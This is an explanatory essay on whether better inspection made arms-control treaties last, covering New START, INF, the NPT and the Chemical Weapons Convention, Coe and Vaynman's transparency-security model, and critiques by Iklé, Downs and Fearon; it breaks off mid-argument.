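# Did Better Inspection Make Arms-Control Treaties Last?

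## How arms treaties are checked, and what became of six of them

Arms-control treaties are agreements in which states, usually rivals, limit or ban some of their own weapons because others do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on strategic (long-range) nuclear forces in May 1972, and could check compliance only from outside, with satellites and other remote sensors. Later treaties added data exchanges, then inspections at the other side's missile bases. Checking improved greatly over half a century, but most of the treaties between Washington and Moscow still ended. New START, the last treaty that capped their strategic nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

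Did these treaties end because the parties could not detect cheating, or because one of them no longer wanted the treaty? If hidden cheating was the problem, better sensors and more inspectors should make treaties last, and near-perfect verification by AI might make agreements self-enforcing, as some people now claim. If governments left treaties they could already verify, better sensors would not have kept them in.

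### From declaration to response

Monitoring means collecting information, by any means, about what a treaty party does. Verification means using that information, under agreed rules, to judge whether the party is complying. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* makes the same distinction and places the judgment at the political level. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations lexicon of the field, instead count monitoring as the first part of verification. The narrower sense of verification is useful because a government can see clearly what a party has done and still dispute whether it complies with the treaty.

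Checking usually starts with a declaration in which each party lists the number, type and location of the items that the treaty limits. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) describe the system that negotiators worked out in the 1980s, in which every missile, launcher or bomber stays on the list from the day it is added until its owner destroys or converts it. Inspectors then check the lists by visiting a sample of bases, often enough that a false entry runs a real risk of discovery.

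The next step is to judge whether a party has complied. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, point out that the US-Russian treaties created no independent body to collect data, settle disputes or enforce compliance. Each government analysed the evidence and decided for itself. Both the evidence and the treaty text can be ambiguous, which leaves room for political motives in what looks like a technical finding. Treaties with many members often give the monitoring and much of the analysis to an international organisation, but according to Tulliu and Schmalberger, the parties still decide whether someone has broken the rules.

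A party with doubts raises them in consultation. The 1972 SALT I package had a Standing Consultative Commission, the 1987 INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, and New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Most of the questions these bodies received were technical, and an explanation or a change of procedure could settle them. Mayhew and colleagues emphasize timing and privacy because each side's position tends to become fixed policy once a dispute is public.

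If talks fail, the violation stands unless another party responds. That party can press the violator to return to compliance, refer the case to an outside authority such as the UN Security Council, take military steps that cancel the violator's advantage, suspend its own duties under the treaty, or leave. No outside authority can force a nuclear superpower to comply, so a treaty between two of them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because doing so serves that party better than cheating or leaving.

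No arms treaty can be verified with certainty. From the 1970s on, Podvig and Woolf write, Washington and Moscow aimed to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for the Reagan administration, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty's measures gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful force unnoticed. This standard is meant to guard against breakout, a move from compliance to a militarily useful violation, and breakout time is how long that move takes. If breakout would take two years and a rival would notice within six months, the rival would have at least eighteen months to react and could tolerate missing some small violations. A stricter standard, which requires prompt detection of any violation, however small, needs far more intrusive inspection. States have never agreed on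 which standard "effective" verification must meet.

### The tools

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which it uses without the other side's help. SALT I and its companion, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, relied on them alone. In both, the parties promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. SALT II, signed in 1979, extended the promise to telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. These promises made part of ordinary espionage an accepted treaty activity. Sensors in orbit have to work from a great distance. A state with no satellites also gains nothing from the right to use its own, which is one reason why treaties with many members turned to shared methods.

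In data exchanges, the parties list the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their weapons, and in notifications they report changes between exchanges. START I, the 1991 forerunner of New START, even required a unique identifier on every mobile intercontinental missile. The lists mostly covered missiles, submarines and bombers. The treaties dealt with warheads only indirectly, through counting rules. Mayhew and colleagues say this was because the treaties were meant to prevent a surprise first strike, and a warhead in a storage bunker could not take part in one.

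An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility on a party's territory. It comes in several kinds:

- A baseline inspection confirms the opening declaration.
- An elimination inspection confirms that the owner has destroyed the weapons it promised to destroy.
- A close-out inspection confirms that a site has stopped its former work.
- A short-notice inspection tests whether a declared base holds what the list says it holds, on a day that the host did not choose.

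The INF Treaty added continuous monitoring at the gates of one missile plant in each country, for up to 13 years.

All of these visits go to places the host has declared, so a careful cheater would work somewhere else. Some treaties therefore allow challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice when it suspects another of cheating. Treaties differ on whether these inspections can reach undeclared places and whether the host has a right to refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections as well as routine visits and investigations of alleged use.

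Safeguards are the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member without nuclear weapons must accept them on all its peaceful nuclear activities. For years the agency mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, meaning that the listed material was where the state said it was. Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light in 1991, showed that the agency also needed to check whether declarations were complete. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an add-on agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to places beyond the declared facilities.

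Giving inspectors more access produces better evidence of compliance, but it may also expose secrets that an opponent can exploit. This transparency–security trade-off predates all the treaties named so far. Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The treaty of 1963 therefore did not ban underground tests, but banned those in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could monitor with its own sensors.

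Engineers have found ways to reduce the trade-off. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed an "information barrier", equipment that lets an inspector confirm that an object has the key characteristics of weapons-grade material without seeing the secret measurements. The project lost political momentum before it had resolved how each side could be sure that the equipment worked as claimed.

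### Four ways a treaty stops working

The tidiest way out of a treaty is lawful withdrawal. Arms treaties normally contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after giving notice, usually by citing its supreme interests. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Treaty on Open Skies in 2020. Withdrawal ends a two-party treaty, while a treaty with many members continues among the rest. It may have little point, though, if the member that left was the one the others most wanted to watch.

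Suspension is less clear-cut. A party announces that it will stop carrying out some or all of its treaty duties but does not leave the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and it and the United States never agreed on whether this was legal. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) sets out both positions. The United States treats the suspension as a violation because New START has no provision for suspension. Russia appeals to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, including rules on suspension.

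Some treaties end because their term runs out before a successor is ready, which can happen without any party accusing another or deciding to leave. New START took effect on 5 February 2011 (Woolf, 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). The parties used its one five-year extension in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

Finally, a treaty can stay in force while a party violates it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction there of 42 aerial bombs, part of a chemical arsenal that Bashar al-Assad's government had left out of its declarations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The convention was in force throughout, so counting only the treaties that ended would classify it as a success despite the violation.

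### Three measures of durability

How long a treaty lasted can therefore mean three separate things: how long it stayed in legal force, how long the parties observed its limits, or how long its verification operated.

New START remained in force in its last years even though its verification had stopped. Russia would not resume its part, and the United States then suspended its own. In December 2025, Fella and colleagues still wrote that both countries were understood to be observing the numerical limits. But without inspections and data exchanges, each side had to rely on its own intelligence, which made it harder to tell whether the other was complying.

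The table gives the dates and present state of the six regimes. SALT II is unusual because it never entered into force, as Podvig and Woolf note, yet each side agreed to abide by its terms as long as the other did. That arrangement broke down in the mid-1980s.

| Regime | Dates | What it limits | Verification | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and II, with the ABM Treaty | SALT I and ABM Treaty signed 1972; SALT II signed 1979 | Launchers for long-range missiles, and later bombers; missile-defence sites | National technical means; SALT II added a data exchange | All defunct; the ABM Treaty ended with US withdrawal in 2002 |
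| INF Treaty | Signed 1987 | Bans US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchange, on-site inspection, monitoring at factory gates | Ended in 2019 after US withdrawal |
| New START | Signed 2010, in force 2011 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads a side, plus caps on missiles, launchers and bombers | Data exchange, notifications, on-site inspection | Expired 5 February 2026; no successor |
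| Treaty on Open Skies | Signed 1992, in force 2002 | No weapons; members must admit one another's observation flights | The flights themselves, with images available to all members | US left in 2020, Russia in 2021; effectively defunct |
| NPT with IAEA safeguards | Opened for signature 1968, in force 1970 | Bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them | Safeguards | In force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, in force 1997 | Bans development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | Declarations, routine and challenge inspections, investigations of alleged use | In force |

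Nothing is close to replacing New START. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting its central limits while Russia and the United States worked out a new framework, but President Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the two met President Xi Jinping of China in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but no negotiations are under way.

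The two treaties still in force also have problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) counted all but four of the world's nations as participants in the NPT, but one participant, Iran, may leave. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of parliament were debating an exit in mid-November 2026. Ten days later, the head of the parliament's national security committee said that it would pass the necessary law quickly once the country's leadership decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Syria's standing under the chemical weapons convention, meanwhile, has improved. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention's inspections, restored the country's voting rights in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances",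 as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported.

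## The view that monitoring decides whether agreements hold

People who expect better inspection to make treaties last usually argue from deterrence. A government will keep its promise if it thinks its rival would catch it cheating and make it lose more than it could gain. If both governments are in that position, neither has to trust the other. On this view, treaties fail when one side cannot see well enough what the other is doing.

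The political scientists Coe and Vaynman turned this argument into a formal model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). The world's militaries cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2% of world output. States buy weapons partly to get better terms in their disputes, but two rivals could save that money by agreeing at once on the terms that arming would eventually produce. Coe and Vaynman begin by asking why rivals so rarely do this.

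The usual answer is that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can always let foreign inspectors in. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch a violation immediately, and the other side's intentions would not matter. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to open up that far because inspectors see more than the treaty needs them to see.

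### The players and their choices

The model has two states with a dispute between them. State B can arm, and State A can watch B and respond. (An appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, with much the same results.) The game runs over an unlimited number of periods, and each period goes as follows:

1. A either takes a costly action against B or offers to settle the dispute on certain terms for that period. The costly action could be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own. The model treats all of these alike, and any of them ends the game.
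2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in new weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
4. If the investment succeeds, A learns of it at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ.

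Without a deal, B arms so that it can demand better terms. A then either lets B arm or starts a conflict to prevent it. B also keeps inspectors out because it worries that what they learn would help A fight. B is not trying to hide its intentions, since A already knows that B will arm.

Under a deal, B agrees not to arm, and A offers B better terms than B would otherwise get. A can offer these terms because the deal saves the cost of weapons or war. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and both sides behave as they would have without one.

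### When a deal can hold without inspectors

Suppose first that A relies on its own satellites and spies. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here S is the surplus from the deal, the total value the two states save by avoiding arming or conflict. W is B's value once it has armed successfully, and V is B's value if A punishes it. The discount factor δ, a number just below 1, measures how much the states care about the next period compared with this one.

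The condition comes from comparing what B gets by complying with what it gets by cheating. A can offer B at most the whole surplus, because A would do better without the deal if it gave away any more. With that offer, compliance is worth V + S to B from the next period on. If B cheats, it gives up k now and faces three possible outcomes. With probability λ it gets the weapon, which is worth W. With probability (1−λ)τ it fails and A catches it, which leaves it with V. Otherwise it fails, A notices nothing, and the deal continues. Requiring compliance to be worth at least as much as cheating, and rearranging, gives the condition above. The left-hand side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat.

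As an invented example, suppose δ is 0.99, which makes the whole stream of disputed benefits worth 100. Suppose also that k is 0.2, W is 70 and V is 30. If S is 15, a conflict would destroy 15 of the 100.

| Chance that arming succeeds in one period (λ) | Surplus from the deal (S) | B's temptation to cheat | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 | 1.78 | about 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 7.72 | about 0.40 |
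| 0.2 | 5 | 7.72 | even 1 is too low |

In the first row, A needs only a 7% chance of noticing an attempt in any one period to deter B, because B's programme would take 20 periods on average and A would have many chances to notice it. A B that kept trying would get its weapon before A caught it about 42% of the time, but it would gain nothing on average, because the cost of the programme and the likely loss of the surplus cancel the benefit. Deterrence in this model can work with quite poor sensors if the weapon takes long enough to build.

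In the second row, B's average breakout time falls to five periods, and A now needs a 40% chance of detection in each period. In the third row, the deal saves only 5 instead of 15. Even certain detection would not deter B there, because the most that A can threaten to take away, after discounting, is 4.95, while B's temptation is 7.72.

Coe and Vaynman draw several predictions from the condition. A country already skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring than one that is not, because it would be able to build a bomb sooner. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a ban, since one hidden bomb matters much less to a rival that already has a hundred. Warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because a warship is large and does not look like anything civilian.

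### Perfect inspection and the speed of reaction

Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result is that a deal is always possible if B admits inspectors who learn nothing militarily useful except whether B is arming. This holds however strong B's temptation to cheat, and even if inspection is imperfect.

They explain this by comparing a deal under perfect inspection with no deal. If B breaks the deal, A knows immediately and responds as quickly as it would have without one. A is therefore no worse off militarily, and both sides save money while the deal holds. If this is right, inspection can in principle solve any problem of cheating, and only its side effects can prevent this.

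No chance of detection is high enough in the third row of the table, which seems to contradict the result. The difference arises because the proofs in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* assume that k and λ are as small as necessary. This means periods are so short that B can arm very little before A can react. If λ in the third row falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and nothing else changes, a detection chance of about 0.33 is enough.

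Much of the argument depends on this assumption. Without a deal, A can attack before B has armed at all. Under a deal, A holds back, which gives B at least one attempt to arm before A can respond. A risks little by waiting if one attempt is unlikely to succeed, but if B could complete a decisive weapon in a single attempt, A might prefer to strike first even with perfect inspection. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that earlier models by James Fearon and Robert Powell let each side finish some arming before the other could observe it and react, which they regard as equivalent to a limit on what the other side can observe.

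Short periods are a fair approximation for large missiles and warships, which take years to build. They are a worse one for the last steps towards a nuclear bomb, which Coe and Vaynman themselves describe as small, quick and easy to disguise. The length of a period also depends on how fast A's government can decide and act, which inspectors do not control.

### Why more inspection can make a deal impossible

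Real inspectors also learn other things, such as how a base is guarded and how well its units are trained. Coe and Vaynman include this transparency–security trade-off in the model by assuming that openness improves A's prospects in a conflict and worsens B's.

A deal with inspectors must then meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is the condition already given, with a higher τ because inspectors help A to detect cheating. The security requirement is new:

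1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

X is what A could get by starting a conflict while B was open to inspection and exploiting what the inspectors had learned. The rest of the left-hand side, apart from the 1 for the current period, is what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. Neither state will accept a deal that gives it less than it could get in these ways. The right-hand side is everything there is to divide, so if the two amounts add up to more than that, no terms can satisfy both states.

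The second row of the table (λ = 0.2, S = 15) can show how this rules out every level of inspection. Suppose A can detect nothing from outside, and full openness would shift 10 units of a conflict's value from B to A, with partial openness shifting proportionally less. A deal then needs a detection chance of at least 0.48, a little more than before, because A's stronger position reduces the reward it will leave for B. The security requirement allows a detection chance of up to 0.72, so anything between the two will do.

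If full openness would shift 20 units instead, deterring B takes a detection chance of at least 0.60. But any chance above 0.36 would tempt A to attack, so B would not accept it. No level of inspection meets both requirements, so there is no deal to negotiate.

The trade-off is worse for some weapons and countries than for others. Inspectors need more intrusive visits to monitor small items that a state can make quickly, at many sites, or in factories that look civilian. Those visits do more harm to the state's security if the sites are on military bases or belong to the services that protect the regime. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and slow. Weapons work could take place at any of many military bases, and a state could pass off the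 explosives tests as ordinary ones. They think this is why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. Forty years later, after the discovery of an enormous Soviet biological weapons programme, the United States still opposed routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman quote, it did so mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

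They suggest three things that could ease the trade-off. Better satellites and other remote sensors let A see more without entering B's territory, as happened before SALT I. Open societies have fewer secrets for an inspector to come across. And a neutral inspectorate, if both sides trusted it, could report only whether a state was complying. Negotiators can also redesign the inspections themselves, as they did for the INF Treaty. Vaynman later discussed newer technology, including AI and very small satellites, in a Belfer Center seminar, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*. Sensors that make compliance easier to observe may also reveal targets and other capabilities, so it is not clear that they make agreement more likely.

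### Iraq, 1991–2003

Coe and Vaynman test the theory first on Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 km, and tied sanctions relief to its cooperation with inspectors. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA for the nuclear one. Iraq repeatedly obstructed both. After the United States invaded in 2003, investigators established that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it had planned to resume them once sanctions ended. A deal would have left both countries far better off than the war did.

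The United States and Iraq did not reach an agreement because Iraq was strongly tempted to cheat and the United States could not monitor it from outside. Iraq had already made chemical and biological weapons, had come close to making a nuclear one, and still employed the people who knew how. The United States had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. In 2002, American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that the weapons programmes continued, but they presumed so because Iraq had been so good at hiding things before.

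Only intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington, but Coe and Vaynman argue that these threatened Saddam Hussein's life. The United States was covertly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. He lived in palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping him safe. By their account, nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. On captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

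Their fear had some basis. In early 1999, Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* summarised newspaper reports that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam's security services. The information reportedly helped it choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes. Administration officials acknowledged giving UNSCOM only the intercepted messages relevant to disarmament and keeping the rest. They blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard both its weapons and its regime.

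Springer recounted another report in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. It said that American technicians, without UNSCOM's knowledge, had hidden antennas in the equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The antennas were there to pick up Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM was supposed to be the kind of third party that could check compliance and keep other secrets. If these reports were right, one of the interested governments was listening through its equipment.

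There is therefore good evidence that inspections endangered Saddam, but it is less clear that this danger prevented a deal. The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on the same kind of captured recordings, argues that there was no deal mainly because Saddam came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. As early as August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return.

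The chapter traces how this belief grew. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had not declared, along with records that could have proved it had done so. It then admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew, for fear that anything new would bring more punishment. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen weapons work, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence. Iraq rushed to release documents about everything he might disclose. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to be open, but at the time it made Western governments more suspicious because it showed how much Iraq had managed to hide. UNSCOM began to investigate the concealment itself, which led to more requests to enter palaces and military sites.

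Washington's public statements made matters worse. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes the same trap, in which sanctions stayed in place whether Iraq admitted more or kept denying. She adds that the leadership struggled to control its own officials.

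Coe and Vaynman claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections, the United States would have been satisfied and there would have been no war. In their model, A keeps its side of a viable deal because the deal serves A better than conflict does. But if the United States wanted Saddam gone whether or not he disarmed, even perfect inspections that exposed no other secrets would have gained him nothing. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that the demands themselves threatened the regime, but mainly as an explanation for the years after 1998. The two explanations are compatible, since a ruler who expects no reward has little reason to accept even a small personal risk, but the explanation that Saddam had nothing to gain by disarming does not depend on inspection.

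Coe and Vaynman are also too confident that enough inspection would have satisfied Washington. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, settled the question at modest cost. But the group worked under a military occupation, after the government that might have obstructed it had fallen. While that government was in power, the demands kept growing. A UN panel reported in March 1999 that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone, yet still recommended monitoring that would be "if anything, more intrusive" than before.

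The last months before the war also don't fit either explanation very well. Saddam let inspectors return in late 2002, when the threat of invasion was at its greatest. According to Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectorate that had replaced UNSCOM, Iraqi officials became almost frantic in their efforts to find evidence for the inspectors. The invasion went ahead in March 2003.

### Warships between the wars

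The second test is cleaner because the same countries discussed several kinds of weapon in the same years. Between the world wars, the great powers signed the Washington and London naval treaties, which had no inspections, and agreed to limit the size, total tonnage and guns of their large warships. They also discussed limiting armies and air forces but reached no agreement.

A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty saw no need for inspections to count ships or measure their guns, because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". A builder could hide a little extra tonnage, but not enough to matter. In the model's terms, λ was low and τ was high enough without inspectors.

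Armies and air forces were harder to monitor. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly with men it had already trained, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Governments could not tell from outside where civilian aviation stopped and military aviation began, but inspectors could. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any agreement on land or air forces.

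Britain refused inspection because, according to its internal papers, some of its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the Admiralty considered them tolerable only as long as nobody else knew. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown France how little the promise was worth. American officials similarly worried about what Japan might learn of their defences in the Philippines.

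Coe and Vaynman consider another explanation, that states wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They find little support for it in the conference records or in British and American internal discussions. Each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive, and the conferences never agreed on a definition. The trade-off explains this pattern better. This is the most convincing part of the article because the evidence comes from officials who explained their reasons privately at the time.

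The Cold War, Iraqi and interwar cases cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman infer from this that the trade-off is a common cause of failure. The trade-off did arise in very different settings, but governments in races on that scale had other reasons to keep building, so the cases do not show how often it was the deciding factor.

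### A deal that is possible and a deal that lasts

Warships were no easier to hide in the late 1930s than they had been in the early 1920s, but the naval limits collapsed anyway. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political changes in Germany and Japan. Their theory is about whether states make agreements, what those agreements limit and how the parties monitor them. It explains much less about how long agreements last.

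This follows from the model's assumptions. δ, λ, τ, k, W, V and S are fixed and known to both states, so a deal that is possible in the first period is possible in every later one. Neither state changes government, invents a new weapon, or decides that it can now afford an arms race. A viable deal therefore lasts forever, with no violations or withdrawals.

In practice, these values change. In the second row of the table, a detection chance of 0.40 is enough to sustain the treaty. If the surplus then falls from 15 to 5, perhaps because a new leader thinks his country would win an arms race cheaply, the treaty moves to the third row, where no improvement in monitoring can save it. The model explains why the treaty collapses after the surplus falls, but not what caused the fall.

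In the model, A may miss a violation but never gets a false alarm, and both sides see the same signal. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their main results, though more false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain because a state might be punished even if it complied. The model also leaves out disputes over what a treaty's rules mean.

The model fits lawful withdrawal least well. The nearest equivalent in the model is B's option to shut out the inspectors and arm openly. A higher chance of detection does not discourage this, because B is no longer hiding anything. Inspection affects the security requirement only through X, the advantage it gives A in a conflict, so more intrusive inspection can only make that requirement harder to meet.

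## The view that power and politics decide

Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that a state will end the deal if it catches its rival cheating, and that each state's strength, aims and government never change. Writers who doubt that monitoring decides whether treaties last have challenged each of these assumptions, and their arguments lead to different expectations about how a treaty will end.

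### Catching a violator is not enough

Around 1960, most of the debate over a nuclear test ban was about how to detect secret tests. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this left out half the problem, because a government tempted to cheat also considers what will happen if it is caught. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) distinguishes four consequences: hostile world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military steps that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and military steps that go further.

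Fred Iklé's article "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, made the argument famous, and Roberts (2001) discusses it in detail in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He thought sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them for the sake of policies it cared about more. He also thought that merely restoring the military balance would not deter cheating. He summed up the cheater's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even", meaning that a cheater has nothing to lose by trying if the worst that can happen is that its rival catches up.

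Deterrence therefore requires a response that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. Such a response also burdens the injured country, which has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. A violator that doubts its rival will accept these burdens has little reason to fear inspectors.

With a small change, Coe and Vaynman's model can cover the case where A responds to only some of the attempts to arm that it detects. Deterrence then depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. In one of the earlier examples, A needed a 40% chance of detecting each attempt. If A responds only half the time, it needs an 80% chance. If it responds less than 40% of the time, even perfect monitoring will not deter B.

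Roberts replies that governments have since built much of what Iklé found missing. They have created consultative commissions, review conferences and international inspectorates, and they can take violations of the main multilateral treaties to the UN Security Council. They have also learned to apply sanctions together. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korean leaders to the decisions Washington wanted in the 1990s.

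Roberts found few cases of a violator returning to compliance without a change of regime. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's.

Roberts treated Iraq and North Korea as the two great failures of enforcement. Iraq now looks different, since it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Pressure had achieved more than governments knew in 2001, and they had no convincing way to confirm it. Iklé's question is about what to do once detection has succeeded, so it helps little in a case like this, and the monitoring view is more useful.

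### Compliance with undemanding treaties

Some scholars of international law think Iklé's worry is exaggerated. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the best known of them, observed that states keep most of their treaty commitments even though other states rarely punish violations. They blamed most violations on ambiguous texts, governments that lack the capacity to comply, and social or economic changes that nobody controls. They therefore considered consultation, technical help and openness better remedies than retaliation. They also argued that a high chance of discovery deters cheating by itself, because a known violation is worth less to the violator.

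Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary, because governments choose their treaties and may avoid those that would need enforcing. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears about equally few mistakes in both. This doesn't show that the cuts were harmless, since the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

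Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They show how depth affects enforcement with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% can survive if each country answers a violation by withdrawing cooperation for two periods. As cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but the relationship holds wherever the temptation to cheat grows in this way.

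The arms control examples only partly fit the argument. The SALT I agreement froze launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Good compliance with limits like these is weak evidence that monitoring or anything else restrained the parties. The INF Treaty and START I required much more. START I cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by about 40%. Yet neither treaty had special provisions for enforcement.

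Downs and colleagues answer that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because their depth is judged against the plans of a Soviet government that no longer exists. That is a fair warning about START I, which the two sides signed months before the Soviet Union broke up. It is less convincing for the INF Treaty of 1987, when neither side knew the breakup was coming. Taken too far, this argument would also rule out any counterexample to the theory, since one could explain away every deep treaty by saying that the signatory had changed its mind.

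The interwar naval treaties support Downs and colleagues better. They call the Washington treaty the most ambitious arms control agreement ever, and also the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers came close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. Downs and colleagues cite Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected. The British Admiralty was therefore too confident that nobody could hide a warship's size, though these excesses did not by themselves cause the naval limits to collapse.

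### When the balance of power shifts

A treaty can also fail even when both sides comply and each would punish a violation. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains how two states can fight a war that both would prefer to avoid, even if each knows the other's strength and motives perfectly and those motives never change. This can happen because neither can commit to keeping a bargain once it is strong enough to demand a better one. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem.

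Fearon's model has a rising state and a declining state that dispute something of value in every period. The rising state would win a war today with probability p₁ and from the next period on with probability p₂, which is higher. War would cost the declining state c, and δ again measures how much the states care about the next period. The declining state does better to attack at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

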